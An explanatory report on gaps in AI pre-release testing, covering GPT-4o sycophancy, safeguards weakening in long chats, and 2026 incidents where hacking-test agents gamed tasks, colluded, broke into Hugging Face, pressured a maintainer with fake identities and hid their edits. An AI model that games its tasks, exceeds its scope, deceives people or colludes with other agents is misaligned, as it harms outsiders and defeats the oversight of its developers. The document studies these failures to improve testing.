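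OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had checked before releasing the update. Automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI recorded their ratings and how they used it.

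The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update over a feeling it could not measure, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had noticed something that the measurements missed, but they had not clearly identified it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Others at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. Researchers there were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the checks before release did not yet include this work. Like Mattei's beginners, the testers might have got further with a name for the flaw, and they could have made a stronger case if asked to look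 for it.

The trial with users had a more basic weakness, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. If people give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, they will do so in the trial as well as in training, so the trial is unlikely to expose the problem. The expert testers were useful partly because they judged the model in a different way.

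OpenAI's account covers only one update, about which the testers turned out to be right, so it doesn't show that a company should always act on its testers' feelings. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 20 of 100 updates, and the company later withdraws two of those 20 and none of the others. Someone who studied only the withdrawn updates would think the testers were always right, even though only 10% of the updates that worried them had to be withdrawn. That rate might justify spending another week looking for a problem, but probably not abandoning every update that felt odd. Kahneman and Klein would also ask whether the testers usually learn how their earlier hunches turned out.

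OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, which should help it catch that failure if it recurs. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release on the basis of judgement, even when the measurements look good. The second change matters more for failures that nobody has named yet.

A tester with a security background might well have missed the problem. The safety tests that could block a release already concentrated on malicious users, and the people who noticed something odd were model designers. But hackers at DEF CON in 2023 had found a similar problem in chatbots, which often went along with users' false claims. OpenAI also reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. Red teamers may never have had a chance to examine it, so the incident is weak evidence about what they would have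 missed.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not solve the related problem of ChatGPT reinforcing some users' delusions. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites press reports of such cases and argues that this had been happening before the April update made it much worse. That July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examined the harms from sycophancy in response to journalist Kashmir Hill's article about people who had spiralled after talking to a chatbot. Such stories can't show how often this happens. They also leave it unclear how much the chatbot contributed, because someone already becoming ill may talk to it more.

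In August 2025, in the post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

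An example with invented figures shows why short tests can miss this. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 messages early in a conversation, but once in 200 after the hundredth message. A company could divide about 20,000 test messages in two ways.

| Test | Messages in each conversation | Conversations | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | 20 | 1,000 | About 2 dangerous replies |
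| Long sessions | 300 | 66 | Dangerous replies in about 42 conversations |

The chatbot would look quite safe in the short sessions, but a user who sent 300 messages would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. Nearly all of that risk would come from the last 200 messages, so neither the short sessions at DEF CON nor datasets of single prompts were likely to reveal much of it.

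More time would solve only part of the problem. An adversarial tester usually tries to get one answer that the model should have refused. A vulnerable user might instead receive hundreds of answers that each look kind and reasonable but together support a false belief or discourage them from seeing friends. There may be no single message for a tester to report. A tester who plays a lonely user can also stop at the end of the day, and will not learn whether a real user would have slept less or stopped taking medication. A psychiatrist might recognise early signs of trouble in the conversation, but would still need to follow real users to find out what happened to them.

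People with a security background know that a system's earlier state affects what it does later and that persistence can defeat a defence, so they could easily see the weakening of safeguards as a vulnerability. The automated auditor Anthropic built in 2025 also helped bring out the "spiritual bliss" state, which appeared during long conversations. But when a contest or bounty pays for each success, someone who has already found a jailbreak has little reason to continue for another 200 messages.

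Tests before release catch some failures that affect vulnerable people, such as bad answers on a sensitive subject, but a slow change in the user is much harder to test for. Before releasing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, Anthropic found that some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It mostly dealt with this by changing the standing instructions for its own chatbot, and was still working on a fix in training. Until that fix was ready, products that other companies built on the models would not automatically have had the same protection.

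In its account of the April update, OpenAI mentioned one change that might help, letting volunteers use some new models before the general release and comment on them directly. Volunteers could use a model for weeks and talk about their own lives. But people in crisis may be unlikely to volunteer, and a company that did recruit them would have to protect them from the harm it was looking for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

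In July 2026, AI agents harmed or tried to harm outsiders during tests of how well they could break into systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack these outsiders, and no malicious user was involved. The tests were meant to measure hacking skill, but they also showed what the agents would do to people in their way.

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability in a program to capture a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software.

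Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They got deep into its systems and copied private data. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags.

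Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents joined the attack because they expected it to help with the cheating and because they tended to help other agents. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

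There had been warning signs. On June 26 agents had gained administrator access to the software store, where they were already leaving messages. On July 4 their heavy use of the store caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, fixed the flaw that had given the agents access and switched to a fresh copy of the store. It allowed testing to resume on July 7, and the next day agents found new ways to exchange messages. Fixing the flaw was a normal response to an intrusion, but it did not change the agents' tendency to look for other flaws.

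We can't tell from this whether OpenAI's earlier tests had missed that tendency or its managers had underestimated it. The outside investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators warned that its summaries might be too charitable.

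About 95% of the agents ran on the other model, an internal prototype not intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The incident is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's checks on the models it sells, but it does show that a model can do serious damage before those checks are due.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

On July 28, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. The institute had been testing how well seven models could break into simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

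In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

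The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But the error was not the whole cause, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed.

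Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. To test whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) went back to the point just before the agent submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the agent continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

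After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued to attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although the result depended partly on the wording of the question. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor test of whether the model will take that action during a long, difficult task.

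### What the tests had left out

Anthropic (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access available. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords or keys leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

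Anthropic revised its July 30 account of the incidents as it learned more. It had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that answer despite strong evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed the fourth case.

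Anthropic's account satisfies the rule for inferring a gap better than the others, because the company names the missing test. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its scope and contained conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. Earlier tests had revealed milder forms of the same behaviour. For example, Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Testers had therefore noticed the tendency, but not how much harm it could cause.

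Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's general behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. But during the UK institute's test, it tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI tools, which shows that a model can resist such attacks very well and still attempt them.

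Järviniemi and colleagues later tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
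| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5 made these attempts more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had considered roughly comparable. The earlier rating may still have been right about the models' willingness to do harm, because Opus 4.8 may have been less able to attack rather than more reluctant. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, and it often reached the limit on how much text it could handle before it finished. If ability was the difference, a tendency that causes little trouble in one model could become dangerous in a more capable one.

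The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that they were being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Results also varied with the scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, compared with 1% or less in the UK institute's test. A company that had run only the institute's test might have thought the problem was almost solved.

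Short tests are a problem for agents as well as chatbots. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The most worrying behaviour still appeared only after that review, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

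Security training helped limit the damage in July. General security monitoring alerted UK AISI, which stopped every run within an hour. A member of the public who suspected the malicious code opened it in an isolated environment, and Hugging Face shut out the agents still in its systems. Standard security practice, such as running agents without internet access, could also have prevented much of the trouble, including agents pestering a maintainer.

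But specialists in testing hacking skill had also created the conditions for the attacks. UK AISI gave the agents an open connection because a capable human attacker would have one, and did not anticipate that the agents would use it against real people. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. Rules of engagement like those for human penetration testers would probably have helped, though they would not have been enough. In the later runs, the explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5.

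Someone who followed disputes in open-source software might have foreseen the danger to maintainers. Anthropic describes an earlier incident in which a maintainer rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Anthropic's researchers have since run simulations to look for serious misbehaviour by agents. This is still adversarial testing, and a security specialist could do it well, but they have to treat the agent as a possible attacker as well as a tool whose hacking skill needs measuring.
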